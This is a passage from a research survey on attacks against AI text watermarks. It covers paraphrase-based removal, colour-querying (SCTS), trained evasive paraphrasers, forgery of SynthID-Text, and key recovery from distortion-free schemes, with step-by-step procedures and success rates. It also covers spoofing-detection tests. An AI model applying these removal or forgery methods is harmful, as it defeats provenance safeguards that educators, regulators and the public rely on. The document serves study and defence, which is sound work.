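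In MarkSec, Li and colleagues compared five removal methods that don't require the attacker to steal the watermark's rule first. The table shows the range of their results across the models tested, for the basic green-list watermark on continuations of web text. The first column of percentages covers only texts that the detector had flagged before the attack. The second covers all texts, and counts a removal only if Prometheus, the model that grades text quality, gave the attacked text a score of at least 3.

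| Method | Mark removed | Removed with acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 75–88% | 61–71% |
| Prompting a language model to rewrite the text | 67–88% | 57–78% |
| SIRA, which rewrites suspicious passages | 82–91% | 42–74% |
| Search guided by a quality check | 61–81% | 26–39% |
| Editing guided by the marked model's token scores | 46–68% | 26–33% |

*Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (2025) introduces SIRA, an attack based on the premise that ordinary paraphrasing often leaves parts of the watermark untouched. SIRA uses a second model to compute each token's self-information, −log P(token), which is high when the token is hard to predict. A watermark has most influence where several words would fit, so SIRA rewrites the passages around unpredictable tokens, which are more likely to carry it.

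This targeting gave SIRA the highest average removal rate on web text, but many of its rewrites failed the quality test. When success also required passing that test, asking a language model to rewrite the whole text had the highest average success against each of the six watermarks tested, including SynthID-Text. This is the simplest attack and also one of the most practical, at least when the text is not very long.

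### Paraphrasing with a stolen rule

The main problem with paraphrasing is that the new words are green as often as chance predicts, so they don't offset the green tokens that remain. Jovanović and colleagues solved this with a stolen rule. They reversed the sign of the scores from their forging attack, so that the paraphraser, DIPPER, favours red tokens wherever several words would fit. The attacker needs no further queries to the watermarked model and no access to the detector.

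They tested this on the same long answers, with the same detector and similarity test. The ranges below cover two target models and two sets of prompts.

| Scheme | DIPPER alone | DIPPER with the stolen rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Basic scheme, green tokens boosted | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum of three tokens | 71–92% | 96–98% |

For SelfHash, the average success rate rose from about 2% to 82%. All the methods without a stolen rule averaged below 25%, although repeated use of DIPPER exceeded 25% in two of the four settings. The stolen rule also raised the success rate of PEGASUS, a weaker paraphraser, from 4–15% to 40–84%.

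DIPPER alone did much worse against SelfHash than against the basic scheme. A simple count of intact positions does not explain the difference, since replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves the colour unchanged at 54% of positions under SelfHash and 56% under the basic scheme. The original marks may have differed in strength, or DIPPER's changes may be far from random.

Steering a paraphraser away from green tokens somewhat lowers the quality of its text. Among successful removals from SelfHash, the average similarity score was 0.82 to 0.87 with the stolen rule, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the few removals DIPPER achieved alone. Perplexity also rose, so the wording was less natural. The similarity averages are all well above the cut-off of 0.7, but a paraphrase with a wrong date or a dropped "not" can still score highly.

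The attack can also leave text with too few green tokens. Against the basic scheme, the typical rewritten text had a p-value close to 1, which means it contained far fewer green tokens than ordinary text. A provider could test for too few green tokens as well as too many. An attacker who expected this could reduce the penalty on green tokens. Against SelfHash, the typical p-values were already unremarkable, at 0.03 to 0.2.

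The advantage of a stolen rule disappeared in Li and colleagues' tests, which used a weaker watermark (δ = 2). The attack by Jovanović and colleagues removed the mark from 75% to 88% of the flagged texts, but only 41% to 53% of all texts both lost the mark and passed the quality test. With DIPPER alone, 59% to 80% did. Where ordinary paraphrasing already works, avoiding green tokens lowers quality and gains little. B4, which trains a second model to approximate the marked one, was the only method using stolen information that beat DIPPER in any setting. It was ahead in two of the four settings, by 13 and 3 percentage points, and slightly behind in the others.

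### Asking the model which words are green

Wu and Chandrasekaran's attack, SCTS, needs neither a large collection of answers nor an unmarked language model. The attacker knows the context size and works out the colours of individual words by questioning the marked model:

1. Take a word and its context from the marked text, such as "kernel includes", and have a small model suggest five replacements, such as "contains".
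2. Ask the marked model for a long random sequence of the phrases "kernel includes" and "kernel contains".
3. Count both phrases. If a statistical test finds that one is clearly more common, treat its last word as green and the other as red.
4. If the original word is green and the candidate is red, swap them. Otherwise try the next candidate.

After a successful swap with h = 1, the program skips the next word, because the swap has already given that word a new green list and lowered its chance of being green to γ.

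By choosing red words, an attacker can push the share of green tokens below that of ordinary text. Assume that h is 1, γ is 0.25, 45% of the original tokens are green, and every colour test is correct. By Wu and Chandrasekaran's analysis, the finished text would then contain about 8% green tokens. The expected z-score becomes more negative as such a text grows, so extra length helps the attacker.

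In practice the colour tests were often wrong, though they were right at least half the time, compared with about a third for guessing among "first word green", "second word green" and "same colour". That was enough for SCTS to make the detector no better than chance. On 50 texts from Vicuna-7B with h = 4 and δ = 2, it brought the AUC below 0.5 after changing about 35% of the words, and the texts kept a similarity score of around 0.88. Two earlier attacks, limited to changing half the words, left the AUC at 0.86 or higher. Swapping words without testing their colours also got many texts past the detector, but it never brought the AUC below 0.5.

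Under the assumptions above, the attack would need roughly 900 prompts for a 400-word text, all of the same unusual kind, which a provider could easily notice. It also depends on the model following the instruction to produce a random sequence, which the base version of Llama 2 often failed to do. In MarkSec, SCTS preserved quality well but removed the watermark from only 22% to 49% of the flagged texts, fewer than DIPPER did.

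### Paraphrasers trained to evade detection

An attacker can also train a paraphraser to evade watermark detectors. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) reports that small models trained this way evaded detection at least 96.7% of the time, for at most $10 of computing, even though the provider's model was up to 46 times larger. The trained paraphrasers also outperformed GPT-4o on watermarks they had not been tuned to. An attacker may therefore be able to train a paraphraser on a watermark they control and use it against one they know little about.

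RLCracker, a more recent attack, uses reinforcement learning to train its paraphraser. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it on a different kind of watermark, created by prompt instructions that tell the model to write in a detectable way. When trained on 100 watermarked samples, RLCracker evaded detection on more than 97% of the responses under the most lenient quality requirement. But P-SP similarity fell from about 0.96 to 0.78, and a score for how well the rewrite covered the original content fell from about 4.95 to 3.5.

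Under a strict coverage requirement, RLCracker lost its lead. An ordinary rewrite by a language model did at least as well against all three watermarks tested, succeeding on 37% to 54% of responses, while RLCracker's success rate against one of them fell to about 1%. This agrees with the MarkSec result that the attacks with the highest removal rates damage the text. How much damage is acceptable depends on the user, since a spammer may not mind losing a fifth of the content but a student handing in an essay probably would.

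### The context-size trade-off

A smaller context size h helps the watermark survive edits but makes the green lists easier to learn, so a provider choosing h has to weigh resistance to removal against resistance to stealing.

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) measured both scrubbing and spoofing in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*. They had ChatGPT rewrite watermarked news-like texts, then tested the rewrites for the watermark at a false positive rate of 1%. All the schemes below except Unigram use the "minimum" method.

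| Preceding tokens in the context | Detected after rewriting |
|---|---|
| 0 (Unigram) | 91.8% |
| 4 | 73.5% |
| 8 | 49.5% |
| 16 | 43.1% |
| 32 | 32.4% |

Forgeries based on token counts succeeded much less often as the context length h grew. Some watermarks survived at h = 32 because the "minimum" method does not need all 32 tokens to stay unchanged. If it did, replacing 10% of the text would leave only 3% of positions intact.

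Stealing undermines the case for a small context, because an attacker who learns the rule can use it to remove the watermark as well as forge it. Unigram, which uses no context, mostly survived DIPPER alone, but 66% to 94% of removals succeeded once the attacker had stolen its green list. A large context is also vulnerable. The rule based on the sum of three tokens was the hardest to steal, but DIPPER removed that watermark from most texts without any stolen information.

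The trade-off still matters against people who don't have a stolen rule. A student who pastes an essay into a paraphrasing tool is unlikely to collect 30,000 answers first, so a small context offers protection. That protection would weaken if somebody who had stolen the rule sold a removal service, since they could use the same rule for every customer until the provider changed the key. Shen and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with a scheme in which several context tokens can each preserve the same part of the green list.

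### An argument that no watermark can withstand removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that the problem does not depend on the choice of settings. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions, even if the provider keeps the key and the detector private.

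The argument starts from the observation that an attacker may not need to preserve the text's meaning. Someone who asked for an essay needs only an essay that would get the same grade. The assumptions are that the attacker has

- a quality judge, which can tell whether one answer to the prompt is at least as good as another;
- a source of small random changes, each with some minimum chance of preserving quality, which can lead step by step from any good answer to any other.

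The attacker repeatedly makes a random change to the text, keeping it if the judge detects no loss of quality and undoing it otherwise. This process is a random walk. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original text, a property known as mixing. Neither the changes nor the judge depends on the key, so the final text is unrelated to the watermark. A detector with a false positive rate of f will flag it with probability about f.

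In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees a success rate of about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false positive rate. The rate is halved because this version assumes that the walk works only from answers of at least median quality. If f is 10%, the guarantee is about 45%. If the walk also works from poorer answers, the rate approaches 1 − f, or 90%. The number of attempts grows in proportion to t/ε, where t is the number of steps before the walk's position barely depends on its starting point and ε is the chance that a change preserves quality.

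Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it. A model good enough to produce the text could therefore judge it, and better models should be better judges. They defend the second by pointing out that the attack and the watermark both need prompts with more than one acceptable answer. If only one answer is acceptable, the walk can't move to another, but the provider also has no choice of words in which to hide a mark.

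To test the idea, they attacked 200-token news passages from Llama 2 7B. T5, a smaller model, repeatedly replaced short spans of text, and a reward model trained on human preferences rejected changes that made the text worse. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the basic green-list scheme and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4 found only a slight average loss of quality. T5 could not have written comparable passages alone, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to T5's own attempts in all 40 comparisons. It could still remove the watermark because the reward model checked its changes.

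### Whether the assumptions hold

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found problems with each. To study mixing, they made up to 1,000 changes to a text, then asked language models which of two possible originals it came from. If the walk had removed all trace of its starting point, the models would have had to guess. Llama 3.1 70B identified the right original in 98.8% of the 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the rest.

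This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but the theorem shows only that mixing is sufficient for removal. Removal does not require complete mixing, because a paraphrase can keep a story's plot, and so reveal its origin, while changing nearly all the word choices that carry the watermark.

The evidence about the judge is more damaging. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human verdicts on whether altered texts were as good as the originals and compared them with those of automatic judges. The best judge, a specially trained GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. An attack that relies on hundreds of such verdicts can accumulate many errors.

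When the researchers ran the attacks with a cheaper judge, the walks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. People who reviewed samples of these successes found that quality had declined in 60% of them, which lowers the estimated success rate to about 10%. But these averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, including several that almost never worked, and an attacker would choose the best one. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one watermark 75% of the time, or 49% after adjusting for the human review. With the same adjustment, the best method against the green-list scheme was replacing short spans, which succeeded 23% of the time.

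Small changes also may not connect all good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of two good stories written for the same request, one resembling *Star Wars* and the other *The Lord of the Rings*. The versions in between would probably be muddled, and a strict judge would reject them. An attacker could allow temporary drops in quality or make larger changes, but the theorem as stated does not cover walks that pass through poor answers.

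The experiments used judges and editing models available by early 2025, some of them several years old, so better ones might still remove the watermarks. They do show that the theorem did not describe what attackers could do with little computation at the time. One document-level editor took 213 seconds per step, and Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as general rather than efficient. Prompting a capable model to rewrite the whole text takes one step and, in MarkSec, was about twice as successful as the quality-guided search when success also required preserving the text's quality.

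The theorem is also less useful to an attacker who needs particular content. A random walk may turn one good essay into another, but someone hiding the origin of a translation, a legal argument or a set of instructions has to preserve the text's meaning. This requirement leaves fewer acceptable versions, and the proof does not guarantee that small changes can still reach an unwatermarked one.

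## How well the attacks work on the watermarks now in use

Most of the attacks described so far succeeded against research designs, usually green-list schemes with short contexts. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use newer schemes that leave the average word probabilities unchanged. Google's and Anthropic's watermarks are based on SynthID-Text. In published tests, it was much harder to forge than the older designs but easy to remove by paraphrasing.

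### What the companies have deployed

By December 2024, Google was marking text in the Gemini app and on its website with SynthID-Text, and had released the code. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when EU law changed. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can recognise it as artificially generated or manipulated. Older systems have a transition period. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (May 2026) surveyed the available methods. A code of practice on complying with the duty has about 190 signatories, including Anthropic and several other large providers, which signed in July.

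Anthropic was the first major AI company to implement the rule, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its list of marked models now includes many released before August. For six of these older models, the company warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings for sampling words.

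OpenAI announced textGrain, its watermark for text, on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to apply it within weeks to text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex for eligible users in the EU. Business customers who use OpenAI's API can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI already used Google's SynthID for images, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, but chose its own method for text.

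Few people can use the detectors. Anthropic gives access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some companies that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds the watermark. The code Google released can't check Gemini's text without Google's secret keys.

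These restrictions limit mistaken accusations and deprive forgers of feedback. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses the search attack by Pang and colleagues to illustrate the risk of such feedback.

When it launched textGrain, OpenAI published a technical report and promised to add details and release the technology as open source. The report has prompted outside analysis, including *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), which covers which statistical tests suit the scheme. But Carmona, Irureta and colleagues wrote in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (November 2026) that the versions Anthropic and OpenAI deploy were not public. Attack studies therefore test SynthID-Text as Google released it, on small open models.

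### Choosing words by tournament

SynthID-Text replaces some of the randomness in a model's word choice with numbers computed from secret keys and the last few tokens, and uses them to run a tournament between candidate words. *MirrorMark* (2026) sets out the procedure, which has m rounds:

1. Draw 2^m candidates from the model's own probabilities. The same word can fill several places.
2. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher secret value for this round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
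3. Pair the winners and repeat with the next round's values until one word is left.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a version in which each value is 0 or 1. The system computes each value by hashing the candidate, the preceding tokens and the key for that round.

Suppose that the text so far ends in "cold and", that only three words are plausible, and that the tournament has two rounds:

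| Word | Model's probability | Value in round 1 | Value in round 2 | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 1 | 0 | 42% |
| grey | 30% | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 1 | 43% |

The system draws four candidates, say "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "windy". In the first match, "overcast" beats "grey" 1 to 0. In the second, "overcast" and "windy" tie, and "windy" wins the coin toss. In the final, which uses the second set of values, "windy" beats "overcast" and becomes the next word.

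The last column follows from a simple formula. A round changes a word's probability from p to

p × (1 + g − G),

where g is the word's value and G is the total probability of all words with the value 1. In round 1, G is 0.7, so "overcast" rises to 65% and "windy" to 26%, while "grey" falls to 9%. Applying the formula again with the second set of values gives the final figures. A program can compute these probabilities directly instead of drawing thousands of candidates.

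With these keys, "windy" wins more than twice as often as the model would have chosen it. Other keys or another context would favour other words. Since each value has a 50% chance of being 1, the factor (1 + g − G) averages exactly 1, so every word keeps its original probability on average. SynthID-Text's designers proved that this holds for any number of rounds, and Feng and colleagues use their theorems for their own scheme.

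The detector recomputes the values for each word in a text and averages them. Ordinary text scores about 0.5. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, genuine SynthID-Text output averaged 0.57 to 0.58. Over 200 tokens, this small difference was enough to detect nearly every watermarked text at a 1% false positive rate.

### Leaving repeated contexts unmarked

SynthID-Text also uses repeated-context masking, which means it picks the next word without the watermark if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the response. Otherwise the keys would favour the same words each time a phrase recurred, making a response with many recurring phrases more repetitive than the model's normal writing. With masking, the watermark preserves the average probabilities of whole responses as well as those of single words.

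The rule also leaves an attacker with less evidence. SCTS, for example, relies on phrases that the watermarked model repeats within one answer, and under SynthID-Text most of those repetitions should carry no watermark.

By default, SynthID-Text stores contexts only within a single response, so an attacker can still find the same context marked in many different responses. A longer memory would hide more from the attacker, but *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) points out that it might weaken the watermark and would take more computation.

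### How textGrain limits its own effect

OpenAI's textGrain also uses a key and the context to shift the odds between plausible words. Its new feature is an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. Xiang Li, the technical report's first author, explained the idea in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but under any one key the choice is less random than it is without the watermark.

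Entropy measures how much variety the watermark removes. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit and a 70:30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so a watermark that shifts the odds from even to 70:30 removes about 0.12 bits. A scheme in which the key fully determines the word would remove the whole bit, and the model would give the same answer whenever the context was the same. OpenAI sets a limit on this loss. A higher limit makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves less variety between answers. It should also make the pattern easier to steal, although no one appears to have published an attempt to forge textGrain yet.

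### The first forgery test

Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich published the first test of SynthID-Text against forgery in December 2024. They used the stealing attack they had developed for green-list schemes, without adapting it. They attacked Llama 2 7B with SynthID-Text's default settings because Gemini's app and website were unsuitable for thousands of automated queries. They collected 30,000 watermarked answers of 800 tokens and used Mistral-7B to write forgeries of about 450 tokens. As in their earlier study, they judged success using GPT-4's quality test and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

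The researchers treated SynthID-Text as a green-list scheme with three changes, and added them one at a time:

| Watermark | Answers collected | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Older green-list schemes | 30,000 | above 80% |
| Green list with a longer context | 30,000 | 15% |
| The same, with tournaments | 30,000 | 9% |
| The same, with repeated contexts unmarked (SynthID-Text) | 30,000 | 4% |
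| SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |

The longer context had the largest effect. Tournaments also make the pattern harder to learn, because the attack assumes that the watermark boosts all favoured words equally, as a green list does. In the worked example above, the tournament more than doubles the probability of "windy", slightly lowers that of "overcast" and halves that of "grey", although all three have the value 1 in at least one round. Adding tournaments to an older scheme without lengthening its context cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 30%.

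Masking, which leaves repeated contexts unmarked, reduced forgery further because part of the text the attacker collected had no watermark. But collecting three times as many answers undid the effect of both the tournaments and the masking. At the prices the researchers used for their earlier attack, 90,000 answers would cost about $126. They did not test a larger sample or an attack designed for SynthID-Text, so 15% is not an upper limit.

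Even a 15% success rate would be a serious weakness if forgers could check their drafts with the detector, since about one draft in seven would pass.

Switching to Google's Bayesian detector also helped. It learns from examples of the marked model's answers and of human writing, so it responds partly to the model's style. In the stronger attack, another model wrote the forgeries, and the detector accepted only 5% of them. However, its false positive rate has a weaker statistical guarantee.

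### Forgery attempts since then

Later studies have tested attacks that choose contexts better and attacks that train a student model. The table gives each study's false positive rate as a baseline.

| Attack on SynthID-Text | Marked texts used | False positive rate | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 stealing attack (*Beyond A Fixed Seal*) | 10,000 | 1% | 2–4% |
| Adaptive Stealing (*Beyond A Fixed Seal*) | 10,000 | 1% | 4–13% |
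| Counting words per context (Carmona and colleagues) | 200 | 5% | 5–6% |
| 2024 stealing attack (Carmona and colleagues) | 5,000–12,000 | 5% | 6–9% |
| Distillation (Carmona and colleagues) | 10,000 | 5% | 5–9% |
| DITTO on Dolly prompts (An and colleagues) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 80–87% |
| DITTO on book reports (An and colleagues) | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1–8% |

Adaptive Stealing's forgeries passed detection up to 13 times as often as unmarked text would, so the attack clearly recovered some information about the watermark. But their average score was only 0.504 to 0.507, compared with 0.57 or more for genuine output, and the attack did much better against the green-list watermark in the same study.

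Carmona and colleagues found almost no sign of successful forgery. They ran each attack on two models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B, and tested 200-token forgeries in batches of 600. As a control, they had their counting attacker favour a random list of words, and the detector accepted 5% of those texts too. Their conclusion that watermarks of this kind "cannot be forged" is too strong, because their largest collection had 12,000 texts and the ETH attack improved considerably between 30,000 and 90,000.

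DITTO's high success rate on Dolly prompts is the main evidence that conflicts with Carmona and colleagues' results. Its amplification step doesn't explain the conflict. Even without that step, 32% to 36% of the texts that An and colleagues' student model wrote for Dolly prompts passed as watermarked at the detector's strict setting, whereas Carmona and colleagues' student models barely exceeded chance at a much more lenient one.

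Different settings may explain the gap, since Carmona and colleagues kept the published ones and DITTO's context size is unknown. DITTO's detector was also poorly calibrated. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, it flagged 2% of unmarked Dolly answers from one student model and 10% from the other. The better-supported finding is that forgeries rarely pass as watermarked with the published settings and up to about 10,000 samples.

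### How easily rewriting removes the mark

The longer context that protects SynthID-Text from forgery also makes its watermark easier to remove. In the ETH tests, paraphrasing with DIPPER removed the watermark from more than 90% of texts about 1,000 tokens long. The paraphrases had to stay close in meaning to the originals, and the detector's false positive rate was again 1 in 1,000. DIPPER alone had mostly failed against two older schemes. An attacker hardly needs a stolen rule to remove SynthID-Text's watermark, although adding one raised the removal rate to nearly 100%.

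*Beyond A Fixed Seal* reports a similar result for shorter texts. A detector with a 1% false positive rate still recognised 7% to 19% of the watermarked texts after DIPPER rewrote them, and 1% to 4% when Adaptive Stealing guided the paraphraser.

Carmona and colleagues measured how well a detector could still tell marked from unmarked text after both had gone through the same edit. They define the share of the signal that survives as

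(AUC after − 0.5) / (AUC before − 0.5),

which is 1 if the edit changes nothing and 0 if the detector can only guess. The most damaging paraphrasers left SynthID-Text with 34% of its signal on OPT-1.3B and 32% on Mistral-7B. Removing all punctuation, by contrast, left at least 97%.

Researchers disagree about whether tournament sampling makes a watermark easier to remove. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev suspected that it does. But in Carmona and colleagues' tests, a green-list watermark with a context of several tokens kept only 7% to 20% of its signal, less than SynthID-Text did. That comparison is hard to interpret because, on OPT-1.3B, SynthID-Text raised the text's perplexity by 15 points, while the green-list schemes raised it by about 5. A watermark that preserves average probabilities shouldn't cause such an increase. The software may have sampled less predictable words for SynthID-Text,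 which would have given the watermark more word choices to influence and made it look more robust.

OpenAI has published figures of its own for textGrain, all at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower in mathematics. Replacing words with synonyms had a large effect on 400-token passages, as Fan reports:

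| Words replaced with synonyms | Passages detected |
|---|---|
| none | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these rates mean that the average score had fallen by about a quarter after the first edit and by more than 60% after the second.

OpenAI also says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its watermark resists determined removal. OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that a complete rewrite will. The results for SynthID-Text suggest that a paraphrase well short of a complete rewrite is usually enough.

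### Recovering a key that never changes

A watermark that preserves average probabilities can still be easy to steal. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* attacks a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that has two secrets: a fixed order of all the words in the vocabulary and a fixed sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. At each position, the system adds up the words' probabilities in the secret order until the total reaches the number for that position.

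Suppose the order is "grey", "overcast", "windy", with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1. If the secret number is 0.62, the system picks "overcast".

The revised version of the attack, from June 2025, recovers the two secrets in turn:

1. Prompt the model to choose between two words that it considers equally likely. If the secret number is above 0.5, it always picks the word that comes later in the secret order, and otherwise the earlier one.
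2. Use many such comparisons to sort the vocabulary. The result is either the secret order or its exact reverse. Both work equally well, because reversing the order and subtracting every secret number from 1 leads to the same choices.
3. Use further answers to narrow down the numbers. If the model picks "overcast" in the example, the number must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A different answer might place the number for the same position between 0.6 and 0.7.

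Fully sorting 50,000 words would take roughly 780,000 comparisons, but the researchers could forge the watermark knowing only part of the order. They report successful forgeries on four open models. In one example, the detector's p-value was 0.67 for unwatermarked text, 0.0001 for genuine watermarked text and 0.0002 for the forgery.

The attack assumes that the provider always uses the same order and the same sequence of numbers, and that the model returns the probabilities of its top words. It also assumes a public detector that gives p-values, so that the attacker can check the forgeries. Reusing the order and sequence makes the scheme so vulnerable because every answer adds information about the same few secrets, so a provider should not reuse one sequence for every answer. The attack doesn't apply to SynthID-Text or textGrain, which compute new values from the preceding words, so knowing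 the values after one phrase doesn't reveal those after another.

### Looking for the watermark in Claude

Research on live commercial models has so far focused on whether an outsider can detect the watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran ten versions of a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and none detected a watermark.

Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. The published test puts a chosen phrase in the prompt, has the model copy it, and checks the next word. If the system counts the prompt as earlier text, the copied phrase is a repeated context, so the next word carries no mark. Counting the prompt this way on the open model meant that the test failed to detect the watermark, although the rest of the output still carried it. It is unknown whether Claude works this way.

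Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to write out a forty-digit number and choose one of four fruits. The numbers differed only in their last digit, so a watermark should make the favourite fruit depend on that digit. On Fable, the average share of the favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits, after adjusting for differences between the opening phrases. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 points on Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked.

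These results were inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and had refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked open model also showed a spread of 59 points, so such a spread can occur without a watermark.

A repeat in November gave stronger evidence. By then Anthropic listed both older models as marked. The spread on Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points with identical prompts and no refusals, and its preferences closely followed Fable's. Two newer marked models showed the same pattern, but Haiku 4.5 did not. Desyatirikov thinks the most plausible explanation is a watermark with keys shared between models. If so, an attacker could combine answers from several Claude models to get more data on the same preferences.

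Forging a watermark, however, requires knowing much more about it than noticing it does. The test on Fable used almost 5,000 answers to study nine contexts and four words, while a forger needs to know the preferences in thousands of contexts. Desyatirikov did not try to recover the keys or to forge or remove the watermark.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to document a forgery of a live commercial text watermark. This is only weak evidence that nobody has managed one. Most outsiders can't use the detectors to check whether a forgery worked, and if it did, it would look to the provider like any other positive result.

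The low success rates against SynthID-Text also apply only to attackers who try to learn the rule, and not to piggyback spoofing.

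## Telling forged watermarks from genuine ones

A forgery that passes the detector can still differ from genuine watermarked text. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found that forgers who learn a watermark from a model's answers leave a statistical trace, and they built tests that let a provider find it.

### Where the forger's knowledge runs out

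A forger mostly knows the colours of tokens in word sequences that were common in the answers they collected. In rare sequences, the forger chooses words without knowing their colours, so they pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The provider's system computes every green list from the key, so it can favour green tokens equally well in common sequences and entirely new ones. A forged text should therefore have a larger share of its green tokens in common sequences than a genuine one.

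The test starts from a text that the detector has already flagged, and compares two hypotheses:

- H₀: the provider's system generated the text with the key.
- H₁: a forger produced it.

For each token t, let x_t be 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and let y_t measure how common the surrounding word sequence is. The test statistic is the correlation between the two:

S = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² × Σ(y_t − ȳ)²).

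Suppose two 400-token passages each contain 180 green tokens. With γ = 0.25, both get a z-score of about 9.2. In each passage, half the tokens complete a common sequence (y = 1) and half complete a rare one (y = 0).

| Passage | Green in 200 common sequences | Green in 200 rare sequences | Correlation S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Forged | 100 | 80 | 0.10 |

If colour and frequency are independent in genuine text, √T × S approximately follows a standard normal distribution, where T is the number of tokens. The forged passage has T = 400 and S = 0.10, which gives 2.0. Fewer than 5% of genuine passages would give a value at least that far from zero, so this is weak evidence of forgery. Five such passages from the same source together have 2,000 tokens and give about 4.5. Genuine text would give a value at least that far from zero less than once in 100,000 times.

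### Correcting for predictable phrases

In practice, colour and frequency are not quite independent in genuine text. After "United States of", a model will write "America" whatever its colour. Common sequences contain many such tokens, which the watermark can hardly influence. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the correlation in 1,000 genuine texts and found it negative on average for every context size they tried. If the genuine passage above had 80 green tokens in common sequences and 100 in rare ones, its correlation would be −0.10, and a test based on zero correlation might classify it as a forgery.

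The researchers offer two ways around this. The first, Reprompting, uses the marked model to find out what correlation to expect:

1. Give the model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and let it write a continuation of the same length as the rest.
2. Measure how common each sequence of h + 1 tokens is in a large collection of ordinary text, ignoring the order of the tokens.
3. Compute the correlation for the suspect text without its opening (S) and for the new text (S′).
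4. Compute Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′), where T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts, and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

If the suspect text is genuine, predictable phrases should affect both correlations equally, so Z should be close to zero. But comparing two uncertain estimates adds noise, so a difference of 0.10 between two texts of 375 tokens gives a Z of only 1.4.

The second version, called Standard, needs no new text. It sets y_t to how often the single token h places back appears in human writing. When h is 3, that token helps determine the green list but has little bearing on how predictable the current word is, so the expected correlation is close to zero. When h was 1 or 2, the token was too close to the current word, and the results did not follow the standard normal distribution. Standard is therefore suitable only for the longest context in the main experiments.

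Both versions skip repeated contexts, as the detector does. They also use ranks instead of raw frequencies, which stops a few extremely common phrases from dominating the result.

### What the tester needs

The tester needs the key to recover the colours, a reference collection to estimate frequencies and, for Reprompting, access to the watermarked model. The tester does not need the forger's data or the original prompt. Using the opening of the text in place of the real prompt lowered the detection rate by at most 5 percentage points at a false positive rate of 1%.

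The frequencies in the main experiments came from C4, a large collection of web text. The test was more powerful when the collection was closer to the forger's data, but even a collection of mathematical texts gave reasonable results on news articles forged with the counting attack.

Outsiders can't repeat the test because it requires the key. A company whose watermark turns up on an embarrassing text has an interest in finding that someone forged the watermark, and the public would have to trust the company's result.

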